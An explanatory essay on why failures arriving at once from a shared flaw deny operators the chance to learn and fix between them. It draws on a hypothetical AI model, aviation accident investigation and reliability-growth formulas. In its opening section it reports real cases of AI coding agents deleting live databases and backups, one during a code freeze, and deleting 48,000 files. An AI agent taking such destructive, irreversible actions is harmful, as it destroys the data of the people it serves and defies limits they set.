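# Losing the Chance to Learn Between Failures When Harms Arrive at Once

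## What is lost when failures happen all at once?

When a defect in a widely used product causes harm a little at a time, the people who run the product can study the first cases and repair the defect before most of the harm happens. They lose that chance if the harm comes all at once. Engineers have long relied on the time between failures to learn from them, above all in aviation, where investigators study an accident so that other aircraft do not repeat it. The same concern now arises for artificial intelligence, because thousands of organisations may run copies of one model, and a defect in the model is present in every copy.

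In a hypothetical case, thousands of companies use the same AI model to keep their customer records tidy. When the model processes a record with a blank date, a defect makes it delete the whole table containing that record. In one version, blank dates appear by accident at about one company a week. In another, a hundred of the companies also use the same accounting program, and its maker releases an update at noon that leaves the date blank in every new record. By five o'clock that day, all hundred have lost their tables.

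If nobody intervened, a hundred companies would lose their records to the defect, whether all in one afternoon or one a week for just under two years. But weekly failures leave time for a fix. Suppose the first company notices its loss after two days, and the model's developer needs three more weeks to trace the problem, correct it and send the correction to every customer. Companies lose their records on days 0, 7, 14 and 21. The correction stops the deletions on day 23, after four losses instead of a hundred.

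### Which step comes too late

In those 23 days, the developer went through a learning loop of noticing a failure, finding its cause, making a fix, and applying the fix everywhere the defect exists. Safety specialists in heavy industry describe much the same sequence. ESReDA (2015), a European association for safety and reliability, lists reporting, analysis and planning corrective action among the steps, and warns that learning from accidents is harder than people sometimes think.

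Most of the loop survives in the second telling. Noticing the failure is probably easier, because a hundred companies ring the developer on the same evening, whereas a single company with a missing table may well blame its own staff. Finding the cause may go faster too, since the developer has a hundred cases to compare and all of them received the same update at noon. That help matters because most defects left in large, complex software are "elusive", according to *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a standard source for the vocabulary of computer failures. A defect is elusive when engineers cannot systematically reproduce the conditions that set it off. Making the fix takes about as long in either telling.

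The last step fails for the hundred companies because the fix cannot reach them in time. The first three steps don't help these companies, however well the developer carries them out. The developer can and should still send the fix to every copy of the model, because thousands of other companies run it and may encounter a blank date next year.

Real cases suggest that there is little time to step in while a deletion is under way. According to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, an AI agent misread a routine task at PocketOS, a rental management platform, and wiped its live database and all the backups. Nine months earlier, Fortune (2025) reported, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database with data on more than 1,190 companies during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any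 change. Each failure happened at a single firm, so the chance to learn lay in the time before the next firm's failure.

The PocketOS outage lasted 30 hours, which is the time the firm needed to restore its service, not the length of the loop. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish restoring service, which operators do by a restart or a recovery, from correcting the underlying defect, which engineers usually do afterwards. A company can therefore be running again while every other copy of the model is as dangerous as before.

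### Flaw, trigger, failure

A flaw is a defect in a design, model or procedure that can cause harm each time a certain condition, the trigger, occurs. A failure is one occasion on which the flaw causes harm. In the invented case, the flaw is the model's handling of blank dates, the trigger is a blank date, and each company's lost table is a failure.

Avižienis and colleagues make the same distinctions in different terms. A fault is dormant until a particular input, which they call an "activation pattern", makes it active. Between fault and failure they add the error, a wrong state inside the system that has not yet reached the user and may never do so. Usage in AI policy is looser. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting form, defines a flaw as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a breach of policy on safety, security or other undesirable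 effects, whether or not anyone has been harmed. The narrower sense is more useful here because the argument concerns harm that repeats.

SC Media UK reported a real example of a flaw, a trigger and a failure under the headline *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. A junction is a link that makes a folder stored in one place appear in another. The flaw was the agent's mishandling of junctions, and the trigger was the junction itself. On a computer without junctions, the same agent would not have done this damage. The event counts as one failure, regardless of how many files were deleted, because it happened on one occasion.

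A shared flaw is present in every copy of a system, and AI has made such flaws common. A small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a single vulnerability can therefore cause failures in several sectors at once. Using different models may help less than expected, because the report also finds that separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways.

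Companies that share a flaw fail at the same time only if something triggers it in all of them at once. They share the flaw in both versions of the example, but the trigger reaches them separately in the weekly version and together in the other. For agents that work in a group, a common trigger can be quite small. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that one adversarial prompt, edge case or novel scenario can trigger failures in every agent built on the same model.

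### How long is "at once"?

Failures are simultaneous, in the sense that matters for learning, when they all arrive within a period shorter than the detection lag plus the loop time. The detection lag is the time between a failure and someone recognising it as one. The loop time, written τ, runs from that recognition until a fix is in place across all copies. Whether failures spread over an afternoon or over two years count as simultaneous therefore depends on how long it takes to detect and fix them. In the weekly version of the example, the detection lag was two days and the loop time was three weeks.

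Failures spread over a month can still count as happening "at once". Suppose the model deletes old archives that nobody opens until the accounts fall due, and the first company notices after two months. If a hundred deletions are spread evenly over one month, they will all be complete before anyone knows of the first.

Failures in quick succession can also leave time to act on the first one. A hundred failures between noon and five o'clock come to one every three minutes. Suppose an automatic monitor recognises the first deletion within a minute, and ten minutes later the developer withdraws the model's permission to delete anything anywhere. Four companies will have lost their records (at minutes 0, 3, 6 and 9), the same number as in the weekly example. Withdrawing the permission is crude and disruptive, but it still counts as a fix, and a developer can do it fast enough to prevent most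 of an afternoon's failures.

Nuclear safety analysts also use their purpose to decide how close in time failures must be to count together. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, collects data on common-cause failures, in which several components fail because of a single shared cause and something that couples them to it. The failures need not be simultaneous, but they must occur within a period chosen so that the success of the safety mission would be in doubt.

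For AI, the detection lag is often the larger surprise. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) sorts failures by how they come to light. Some set off an alert within minutes, and some surface after hours or days. Others are silent until an audit, a complaint or a manual review reveals them weeks or months later. Of the 36 public incidents that Bajaj could verify, 53% were silent. The exact figure is not very reliable, because the sample is small, it contains only incidents that somebody eventually made public, and Bajaj classes every failure of the measuring tools themselves as silent by definition.

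[Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "The exact figure deserves caution: the sample is small, it contains only incidents that somebody eventually made public, and Bajaj classes every failure of the measuring tools themselves as silent by definition."]

Failures spread over years can have the same effect as failures that happen all at once if nobody recognises them, because the time between them then gives no protection. Bajaj gives the example of Horizon, an accounting system that the UK Post Office ran from 1999. Over the years it produced false discrepancies, which led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 sub-postmasters. Horizon was not AI, but AI systems can fail in the same way. Auditors treated the system's output as the truth, so the audits that should have exposed the flaw seemed to confirm the discrepancies instead.

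Automated monitoring shortens the lag only for failures the monitors can detect. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Detection can be even harder when several agents built on one model check each other's work, because they may all make the same mistake, and their agreement then looks like confirmation.

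Some of the delays in the loop time occur between organisations. Longpre and colleagues found that groups receiving a report of an AI flaw do not pass it on by default. If the flaw affects models from several developers, the person who found it has to report it to each of them, so one developer may finish its fix before another hears of the problem.

### The argument in steps

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

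1. One flaw can cause many failures, because its trigger can occur many times or in many copies.
2. Once operators recognise a failure, they can find the flaw and put in place a fix that prevents at least some of its later failures.
3. This takes them time, namely the detection lag plus the loop time.
4. A fix prevents no failure that has already happened.
5. When the failures are simultaneous, all of them have happened before the fix is in place. When they are spread widely enough, some have not.
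6. Therefore, if the flaw would otherwise cause the same failures in both cases, it does more harm when they are simultaneous.

Most of this argument is close to arithmetic. Its main empirical claim is the second premise, that operators can and do turn a recognised failure into protection. The amount of protection depends on the fix quality, q, which is the share of later failures that the fix prevents. In the weekly version, four companies are affected if the fix is perfect, 52 if it prevents half of the remaining 96 failures, and a hundred if it is useless, the same number as in the afternoon version.

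Operators may also waste the time between failures. Cooke (2003), in *Learning from Incidents*, observes that many disasters have occurred because organisations ignored the warning signs of earlier incidents. The argument for spreading failures out therefore depends on how often people learn from the early ones.

Simultaneous failures take away a chance to learn mainly when they share a cause. If a hundred companies lose their records to a hundred unrelated flaws, repairing one flaw does nothing for the other 99 companies, so it makes little difference to learning whether the losses take an afternoon or two years.

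The loop can also begin before any serious harm. A near miss is an event that reveals a flaw but does little or no damage. For example, a blank date in March might make a company lose its table, which it restores from a backup in ten minutes. If the company tells the developer, the developer can fix the flaw before the accounting update goes out in June. People therefore lose the chance to learn before a sudden disaster only if there were no warnings or nobody collected them. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries gather near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

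### Same flaw or same number of harms

People who say that simultaneous harms are worse may be making either of two comparisons, and the argument supports only one of them directly.

In one comparison, the flaw is the same but the timing of the failures differs. Four companies lose their records if the failures come weekly, and a hundred do if they all come in one afternoon. The second case is worse because 96 more companies are harmed, which is a reason people can accept without any special view about catastrophes.

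In the other comparison, a hundred companies lose their records either over two years or in one afternoon. The slow case can still reach a hundred if the operators learned nothing, if their fixes failed, or if the flaw would have hit many more companies without a good fix. Both totals are a hundred by assumption, so learning cannot have made one smaller than the other. Someone who still judges the afternoon worse needs a further reason, or is mistakenly imagining that the slow failures would have stopped at four. Whether the argument is valid does not depend on how much of the common intuition comes from that mistake.

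Incident statistics can make the two comparisons even less clear. Sidhu and colleagues list as open problems whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many, and how to count harm spread across many deployments of one model. If a database logged the afternoon's failures as one incident and the weekly deletions as four, the slower version would look four times as bad, although it harmed 96 fewer companies.

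The same number of harms may be worse when they arrive at once, because they overload responders, economic losses can grow faster than the damage itself, and many people have a moral or social aversion to catastrophe.

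## How does aviation turn one accident into protection against the next?

The argument for spreading failures out depends on people being able to use one recognised failure to protect against later ones. Commercial aviation is the usual example. Hundreds or thousands of airliners share the same design, so they also share any defect in it. When one crashes, the others are normally still in service, so investigators, manufacturers and regulators have a chance to find the defect and remove it from the rest of the fleet.

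### From wreckage to a binding order

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation, contains the international rules for investigating accidents. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, summarizes them in *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026). The country where the accident happened must investigate or delegate the work to another country. It must also protect the evidence, keep the aircraft in safe custody, and notify the country of registration and the home countries of the operator, designer and manufacturer. Each of those countries may send a representative. News of a crash therefore reaches the people who can change the design everywhere, even if they are on another continent.

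In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents. According to the NTSB's *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident* (2024), its team typically spends four to ten days at the site. Investigators collect wreckage and maintenance records, conduct interviews, and look for the recorder that logs the aircraft's movements and systems and the one that captures sound in the cockpit. The airline, the manufacturer and the unions supply experts with technical knowledge that the NTSB may lack. These experts help establish the facts but take no part in the analysis. The board's five members vote on the probable cause.

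Annex 13 requires the investigating body to be independent of the aviation regulator. One reason, according to the NTSB, is that it often has to examine whether the regulator helped cause the accident. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* describes prevention as the sole objective of an investigation, which does not apportion blame or liability. US law goes further and bars NTSB reports from civil suits for damages, as *National Transportation Safety Board (USA) (NTSB)* explains. A manufacturer still has reasons to be guarded, but what it admits to investigators is at least less likely to be used against it in court through the board's report.

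Annex 13 calls for a preliminary report within 30 days of an accident that draws heightened public attention, and a final report within a year if possible. The NTSB allows itself 12 to 24 months, according to *The Investigative Process*. The final report contains safety recommendations, which recipients may reject. As of 2014, recipients had adopted 73% of about 14,000 NTSB recommendations in whole or in part, according to the encyclopedia entry *National Transportation Safety Board*.

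Protection can come well before the final report. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB issued urgent recommendations in March. The Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The investigation ran until early 2026.

Regulators can also make a fix compulsory by issuing an airworthiness directive. Under the eCFR's *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues one when it finds an unsafe condition in a product and considers the condition likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design. These criteria come close to a legal definition of a shared flaw. The FAA typically publishes a proposal before the final rule. For foreign-built aircraft, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* explains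 that the agency usually acts on the foreign regulator's findings, so one regulator's finding can protect passengers in many countries.

The procedure often fails long before it produces a directive. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, found that countries had completed only 63% of accident reports from 2019 to 2023 in line with their obligations. Some existing reports are not public, and others lack clear recommendations.

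### The Comet flew again before anyone knew the cause

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered passenger service in May 1952. On 10 January 1954 a Comet climbing out of Rome broke up at about 27,000 feet and fell into the sea near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), suspended its Comet passenger services at once.

A committee from the airline, the manufacturer and the certification board then tried to think of everything that could have destroyed the aircraft. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Civil Aircraft Accident* (1955), the report of the public inquiry, describes their reasoning. They thought fire was the most likely cause, but also considered gusts, vibration of the control surfaces and metal fatigue (cracks that grow under repeated loads) in the wing. Engineers modified the fleet to guard against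 these and other possible causes. The committee did not suspect fatigue in the cabin wall, because de Havilland had pressurised a test section 18,000 times in 1953 before it cracked, and no Comet had then made more than about 800 pressurised flights.

The minister's safety advisers acknowledged that nobody had found a satisfactory explanation for the crash, but they saw no reason to impose special restrictions. Passenger flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April, another Comet that had taken off from Rome broke up near Naples, at about the same height and after about the same time in the air as the first. All 21 people on board died. BOAC grounded its Comets again, and by 12 April the minister had withdrawn the whole fleet's certificate of airworthiness.

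On 18 April Sir Arnold Hall, who directed the government's Royal Aircraft Establishment, decided to test a complete cabin. His staff put a Comet in a tank, filled both with water, and pumped more water into the cabin to reproduce the pressure of one flight after another. If they had used air, the cabin would have burst like a 500 lb bomb and destroyed most of the evidence. This aircraft had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. After another 1,830 simulated flights, the cabin split, starting at the corner of a window. The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 flights and the Naples aircraft 900.

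The 1953 fatigue test misled everyone because de Havilland ran it on a section that engineers had already pressurized to twice the working level to check its strength. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* explains that this overload changed the metal at the window corners and made it more resistant to fatigue. No Comet in service had been overloaded in this way. From 1956, British rules extended the lesson to other manufacturers' aircraft by requiring a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not been used for strength tests.

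The engineers worked hard in the 71 days between the suspension and the resumption of flights, but their modifications did nothing about the flaw that had destroyed the aircraft, so the fix quality was close to zero. Grounding the Comets was a complete fix for as long as it lasted, and it required no knowledge of the cause. It was similar to withdrawing an AI model's permission to delete anything while its developer looks for the bug. The mistake was to replace the grounding with modifications based on guesses.

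Investigators may also have missed the flaw eight months before the Elba crash. In May 1953, a Comet carrying 43 people broke up in a thunderstorm near Calcutta, and an Indian court attributed the loss to the storm. In March 1954, the minister's advisers wondered whether the two crashes had a common cause, but the official explanation never changed.

### The A320 order came within a month

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancun to Newark pitched nose down in smooth air without a command from the pilots. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement after four or five seconds. The aircraft lost about 100 feet of altitude and 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. The incident was far less serious than the Comet accidents.

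Data from the flight recorder led JetBlue's technical staff to one of the elevator aileron computers, which help control the aircraft's pitch and roll. The airline replaced it and reported the fault to the FAA. US investigators also notified their counterparts in France, where the aircraft was designed. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French agency BEA, adds that the upset probably happened during a switch between these computers.

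On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls of A320-family aircraft. The vulnerable computers ran software version L104. Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) reported that some 6,000 aircraft were affected, more than half of the family then in service. EASA, the European regulator, issued an emergency directive the same day, effective on the 29th. Airlines had to replace or modify each affected computer before the next flight. The only exception allowed up to three flights, without passengers, to reach a place where mechanics could do the work.

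EASA issued its emergency order before the cause was proven, and two months before the NTSB published its preliminary report. The EASA *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, still describes the computer's malfunction only as a possible contributing factor, based on a preliminary assessment by Airbus. EASA feared that, in the worst case, the same fault could move the elevators far enough to overstress the aircraft's structure.

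It helped that operators could fix the problem by going back to the previous version of the software, though that version had its own shortcomings. A post on a system-safety mailing list, *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, points to a FlightGlobal article that links the grounding to an update designed to protect against loss of control in flight. If that is right, a safety update had introduced a new danger.

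The loop time was about 30 days, because after 29 November no airline could legally carry passengers on an unmodified aircraft. The whole fleet kept flying with the flaw for most of that time. If each aircraft made four flights a day, that comes to 720,000 flights. Airlines avoided a disaster over that many flights only because the flaw very rarely caused a dangerous failure, or because they were lucky.

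### Flying has become much safer

Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, measures safety by the chance that a passenger who boards a flight will be killed. MIT News' *Study*, an article on his paper with Jan Reig Torra, gives these worldwide figures:

| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
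| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of 39 over the whole period, or by about half every decade. More recent IATA data also show a decline, from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

Figures for a single year are much less informative. IATA recorded a rise in fatal accidents from seven in 2024 to eight in 2025, while ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, recorded a fall from ten to four. The two organisations use different criteria for which accidents to count. Both found that deaths rose, largely because one crash in 2025 killed 260 people.

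### How much of the fall did investigation cause?

Investigation is only one possible reason flying has become safer. Engines, navigation, pilot training, simulators and the systems that warn crews of terrain or other aircraft have also improved since the 1960s. Barnett mentions collision avoidance equipment, training and the work of the FAA and NTSB as likely contributors, but the paper mainly measures the trend and does not estimate how much each contributed. The NTSB acknowledges in its annual report that its full impact is difficult to quantify, because it measures success by injuries and deaths that do not occur.

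One could hope to learn something from differences between regions, since some complete far more of their investigations than others. IATA publishes both completion rates and accident rates:

| Region | Reports completed as required, 2019–2023 | Accidents per million flights, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth of Independent States | 81% | 2.26 |
| North America | 78% | 1.33 |
| Europe | 75% | 1.11 |
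| Asia-Pacific | 68% | 0.99 |
| North Asia | 67% | 0.18 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 67% | 1.01 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 60% | 2.02 |
| Africa | 19% | 9.37 |

Regions that complete more of their accident investigation reports don't consistently have fewer accidents. Africa has by far the lowest completion rate and the highest accident rate, but the pattern disappears when Africa is excluded. The Commonwealth of Independent States has the highest completion rate and the second-highest accident rate, while North Asia is the safest region with a middling completion rate. There is little reason to expect a close match, because a region benefits from other regions' investigations whenever it flies the same aircraft. A government that lacks the money to investigate accidents probably also lacks money for inspectors and runways.

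Comparisons between countries and between airlines suggest that published lessons are not enough. Barnett found 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding in 2018–2022 in the countries with the weakest safety records as in those with the strongest. Sorting countries by their records makes some gap inevitable, but one this large is hard to explain by a lack of available findings. Airlines on the register of IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, against 2.55 for the others. Well-run airlines may be more likely to join the register, so this difference does not prove that audits work, but it suggests that much depends on how an airline uses knowledge available to all. ICAO's audits also show that one of national regulators' greatest weaknesses is resolving safety issues they have already identified.

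Separating investigation from technology is also somewhat artificial, because without investigations nobody would know which types of accident have historically killed the most people. ICAO concentrates on those types, such as flying a working aircraft into the ground, and promotes terrain warnings and training to prevent them.

Researchers could get better evidence by following one flaw at a time. They could count how often a failure occurred before and after its fix, or compare aircraft that received a warning system early with similar aircraft that received it late. That comparison is nearly impossible when an emergency directive leaves no unmodified aircraft. The case for investigating individual flaws is already fairly strong, because the tank test revealed a danger in the Comet that the best engineers in the country had looked for and missed. However, it is unknown how much investigation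 contributed to the 39-fold improvement.

Even if investigation accounts for only a modest share of the fall in risk, it would still matter, because safety improvements multiply. Suppose the 39-fold fall had four equally effective causes, including investigation. Each would have cut the risk by a factor of about 2.5 (2.5⁴ ≈ 39). Without investigation, passengers would then face about two and a half times today's risk.

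### What the loop depends on

Aviation accidents are rare and usually happen separately. IATA counted eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, an average of one every six or seven weeks. A typical investigation takes much longer than that, but the time between failures caused by the same flaw matters more.

For mechanical flaws, small differences between aircraft help lengthen the time between one failure and the next. The Comet inquiry noted that structures built to the same drawings vary in the thickness of their metal and the stress around their rivets, so the number of flights before a fatigue failure can vary by a factor of at least nine. If every Comet cabin had burst on its thousandth flight, aircraft that entered service together could have broken up within weeks of each other. Copies of a program don't vary in this way. Solar radiation, the trigger for the A320's software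 flaw, could also reach many aircraft on the same day, so it was fortunate that the upset near Tampa was the only one.

Evidence must also survive. JetBlue's staff could identify the suspect computer from recorded data. The Comet investigators had to rely heavily on wreckage, and the navy had recovered only part of the Elba aircraft when flights resumed in March 1954. By the end of August it had raised about 70%, using underwater television for the first time in such a search. The Naples aircraft lay in much deeper water. The minister told Parliament that because salvage was impossible, the court could give no positive answer about the cause of that crash (Hansard, 1955).

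A shared design exposes thousands of aircraft to the same flaw, but it also means that one finding can protect all of them. If every A320 had used different software, Airbus would have learned little about the other 6,000 from the upset near Tampa. Airlines would have faced many separate flaws, and it might have taken a separate accident to find each one.

Someone must also have the power to ground the fleet while engineers work. BOAC voluntarily suspended Comet flights in January 1954, but the minister did not withdraw the aircraft's certificate until April. In November 2025 EASA could compel the operators of some 6,000 aircraft to act at once. Such power is useful only if regulators use it in time, which is the central question in the later cases of the DC-10 and the Boeing 737 MAX.

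Finally, people have to report events that hurt nobody. They will be reluctant if they could be punished for it, which is another reason to keep safety work separate from blame. EASA's A320 directive invites reports of similar faults in parts it does not cover. Airlines also pool incident reports through IATA, which found that reported cases of false satellite-navigation signals rose by 193% between 2023 and 2025. Such signals can mislead an aircraft's navigation systems, and the reports give airlines and regulators a chance to respond before the problem causes a crash.

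## How much harm does time between failures prevent?

Whether the A320's loop time of about 30 days was long or short depends on how quickly the flaw would have caused failures. A simple formula combines the two to give a rough estimate of how much harm people can prevent when failures are spread out.

### A formula for the share prevented

Suppose a flaw would cause N failures, evenly spaced over a period T, if nobody ever fixed it. People recognise each failure with probability d. After recognising one, they need the loop time τ to put a fix in place everywhere. The fix then prevents a share q of the failures that would have come later. The share of all N failures that they prevent is roughly

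share prevented ≈ q × (1 − 1/(dN) − τ/T)

or zero if the bracket is negative.

The term 1/(dN) is the share of failures that have happened by the time someone first recognises one. If people recognise one failure in ten, this takes ten failures on average, and in general it takes 1/d. Dividing by the total number of failures, N, gives the share.

The term τ/T is the share of failures that happen while people work on the fix. Because the failures are evenly spaced, 4% of them happen during a loop that takes 4% of the period. The share left in the bracket would come after the fix, which prevents a fraction q of those failures.

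In one example, N = 100, d = 1, τ = 4 weeks and q = 0.8. If the failures would be spread over 100 weeks, the formula gives 0.8 × (1 − 0.01 − 0.04) = 0.76, so 76 failures are prevented and 24 happen. The table shows the results for this case and three others, including when the remaining failures happen.

| Period T | Chance of recognition d | Before anyone notices | While people make the fix | Despite the fix | Total that happen | Prevented |
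|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 weeks | 1 | 1 | 4 | 19 | 24 | 76 |
| 100 weeks | 0.1 | 10 | 4 | 17 | 31 | 69 |
| 10 weeks | 1 | 1 | 40 | 12 | 53 | 47 |
| 4 weeks | 1 | 1 | 99 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The formula treats failures as a steady flow, so it can be off by a failure or so. It also assumes that people who recognise a failure do so immediately, so any detection lag should be added to τ. For the weekly deletions in the earlier example, with a lag of two days, a loop time of three weeks and a perfect fix, the formula gives 95.7 failures prevented, while the exact count was 96.

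The formula errs more seriously when people are likely to recognise only one or two failures in the series. With d = 0.01 and the other values as in the first row, it gives zero, because on average it would take a hundred failures before anyone noticed. But there is a 63% chance that somebody recognises at least one of the hundred, and sometimes it will be an early one. Averaging over all possibilities gives about 27 failures prevented. The formula is reasonably accurate once dN is above about three.

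### Which variable matters most?

When failures are spread over 100 weeks, fix quality (q) matters most. Of the 24 failures that still happen, 19 happen despite the fix. Raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 would prevent nine or ten more failures, while halving the loop time would prevent only one or two more.

Over 10 weeks, halving the loop time would prevent 16 more failures, compared with six more from raising q to 0.9. If all the failures come within four weeks, even a perfect fix prevents none of them unless it arrives sooner, and a two-week loop would prevent 39.

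Recognition matters most when people miss nearly all the failures. If they recognise half of them, it takes two failures on average for them to notice the problem. If they recognise one in 20, it takes 20. Bajaj's finding that about half of public AI incidents were silent for weeks or months suggests that poor recognition could limit learning from AI failures, though the study measured how failures came to light and did not estimate the share that people recognise (d).

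Spreading failures out has diminishing returns. Going from 4 weeks to 40 prevents 71 failures, and going from 40 weeks to 400 prevents only seven more. Most of the benefit comes from spreading the failures over about ten loop times.

The results depend only on the ratio of τ to T, so they hold on a scale of minutes as well as years. Any estimate for AI therefore depends heavily on how fast developers actually are.

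### One shared flaw or a hundred separate ones

N is the number of failures that a single flaw would cause. If a hundred companies lose their records to a hundred separate flaws, and each flaw strikes once, then N is 1 for each flaw. The term 1/(dN) is then at least 1, and there is nothing left for a fix to prevent. Using the same values as before, this gives four cases:

| | Failures spread over 100 weeks | All failures within 4 weeks |
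|---|---|---|
| One shared flaw | 24 happen | 100 happen |
| 100 separate flaws | 100 happen | 100 happen |

Learning prevents a lot of harm only when the companies share a flaw and fail at different times, because one fix can then protect every company that has not yet failed. If a common trigger reaches all the companies at once, they lose this benefit and do as badly as if their flaws had been unrelated.

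In this table, sharing a flaw never does worse than having separate flaws. So if the number of failures would be the same without any fixes, an argument for using many different AI models can't rest on that number alone. It could rest on the harm caused by failures happening at once, such as overloaded responders, or on some companies' systems still working and being able to take over from the others.

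The table also doesn't show how likely each case is. Suppose each of a hundred companies has a 1% chance of losing its records on a given day. The expected number of losses that day is one, whether or not the companies share a flaw. But the chance that all hundred fail that day is 1 in 100 if they share a flaw and a common trigger, and 1 in 10²⁰⁰ if their flaws and triggers are independent. So the top right cell of the table is the one to worry about, because the bottom right cell is very rare in practice.

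Real flaws also fall between the two rows. If ten flaws would each cause ten failures over 100 weeks, and people can work on all ten flaws at once, they prevent about 69 of the 100 failures. People can also learn about one flaw from another if the two have enough in common, as when the Comet crashes led to stricter cabin tests for aircraft of other designs.

For ordinary software, the spacing of failures depends almost entirely on when something triggers them. The US National Academies, in a chapter on reliability in defence purchasing, note that code responds identically each time it performs the same operation. Any randomness comes from when those operations occur. AI models fall between ordinary software and aircraft parts, since the same model can give different answers to the same question.

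### Do different AI models share flaws?

Companies that buy models from different developers may still get models with the same flaws. *International AI Safety Report 2026* already raised this possibility, and more direct measurements now exist. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on legal questions with a fixed set of answers. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but that answer did not always win the vote.

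Almost all models are prone to some of the same wrong answers, so 87% may overstate how similar two particular models are. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this. They compared 38 models in pairs on ten benchmarks and estimated how often each pair would give the same wrong answer by chance, based on each model's error rate and how other models answered the question. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, pairs typically scored about 0.14. The pairs whose writing differed most in its sequential patterns scored 0.09, compared with 0.17 for the most similar pairs.

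Of the two results, the corrected score is the better guide to whether a company could reduce shared errors by choosing a different pair of models. But companies can still fail together if one unusual input would fool nearly every model, and those failures are no less serious because the input was misleading. Both results come from answers to test questions, so neither shows how often AI agents would cause harm at the same time.

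When several developers' models have the same flaw, a common trigger can reach all the models at once, but one developer's fix protects only its own customers. If three developers have equal shares of the market and only one fixes the flaw, q for the whole market is at most a third.

Shared errors can also lower d when one model checks another's work. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had some models grade others' answers. The graders marked a wrong answer as correct if they would have given the same answer, so they systematically overrated models less accurate than themselves. The researchers also found that more accurate models had more correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. If that continues, automated checking may not catch more shared flaws as models improve.

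### How engineers model learning from failures

Engineers use reliability growth models to describe how systems improve as people find and fix faults. The Goel–Okumoto model, a standard one for software, is close to the formula above.

Suppose a program starts with about *a* faults, and each fault that is still present causes failures at a constant rate *b*. Write m(t) for the expected number of failures by time t. According to *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013), the model assumes that engineers remove a fault instantly and perfectly when it causes a failure. By time t they have therefore removed m(t) faults, and a − m(t) remain. New failures arrive in proportion to the remaining faults:

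dm/dt = b(a − m(t))

Since there have been no failures at the start, the solution is

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

For example, suppose a program has 100 faults, each of which causes a failure every 20 weeks on average (b = 0.05 per week). At first the program fails five times a week. After 20 weeks, engineers have seen 63 failures and removed 63 faults, and the remaining 37 cause about 1.8 failures a week. After 100 weeks, the program has failed 99 times. It would have failed 500 times if engineers had restarted it after each failure without removing any faults.

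Finding and fixing faults therefore prevented about 80% of the failures. The formula for a single flaw gives the same answer. Each fault would have caused five failures over the 100 weeks (N = 5), so with perfect recognition and instant, perfect fixes, the share prevented is 1 − 1/5, or 80%. The Goel–Okumoto model in effect uses the best possible values of d, τ and q, so the only harm left is the first failure from each fault.

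The older Jelinski–Moranda model has much the same structure, but it starts with a fixed number of bugs, whereas Goel–Okumoto has only an expected number. *Selecting Best Software Reliability Growth Models* (2020) explains that the number of bugs falls by one after each failure and that the failure rate is proportional to the number remaining. Jelinski–Moranda also assumes that every repair works.

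Military engineers make less optimistic assumptions. The Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011) lists four factors that determine how fast a system improves:

- how quickly testing reveals ways for the system to fail
- how long it takes to analyse them and put corrections in place
- what fraction of the initial failure rate engineers choose to address at all
- how much each correction reduces the rate of the failures it addresses.

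The second is close to τ, and the fourth, which the handbook calls the fix effectiveness factor, is close to q. The third is not a separate term in the formula, but it matters in practice because engineers leave some known flaws alone, such as those in off-the-shelf components. For those flaws, q is zero however much time there is.

The value q = 0.8 is slightly optimistic by these standards. ReliaSoft's *Reliability Growth Analysis*, a guide from a reliability software company, gives a typical average of about 0.70 for government and industry systems. With q = 0.7, people would prevent about 67 failures in the first case instead of 76. It is unclear whether fixes to AI models are more or less effective than this.

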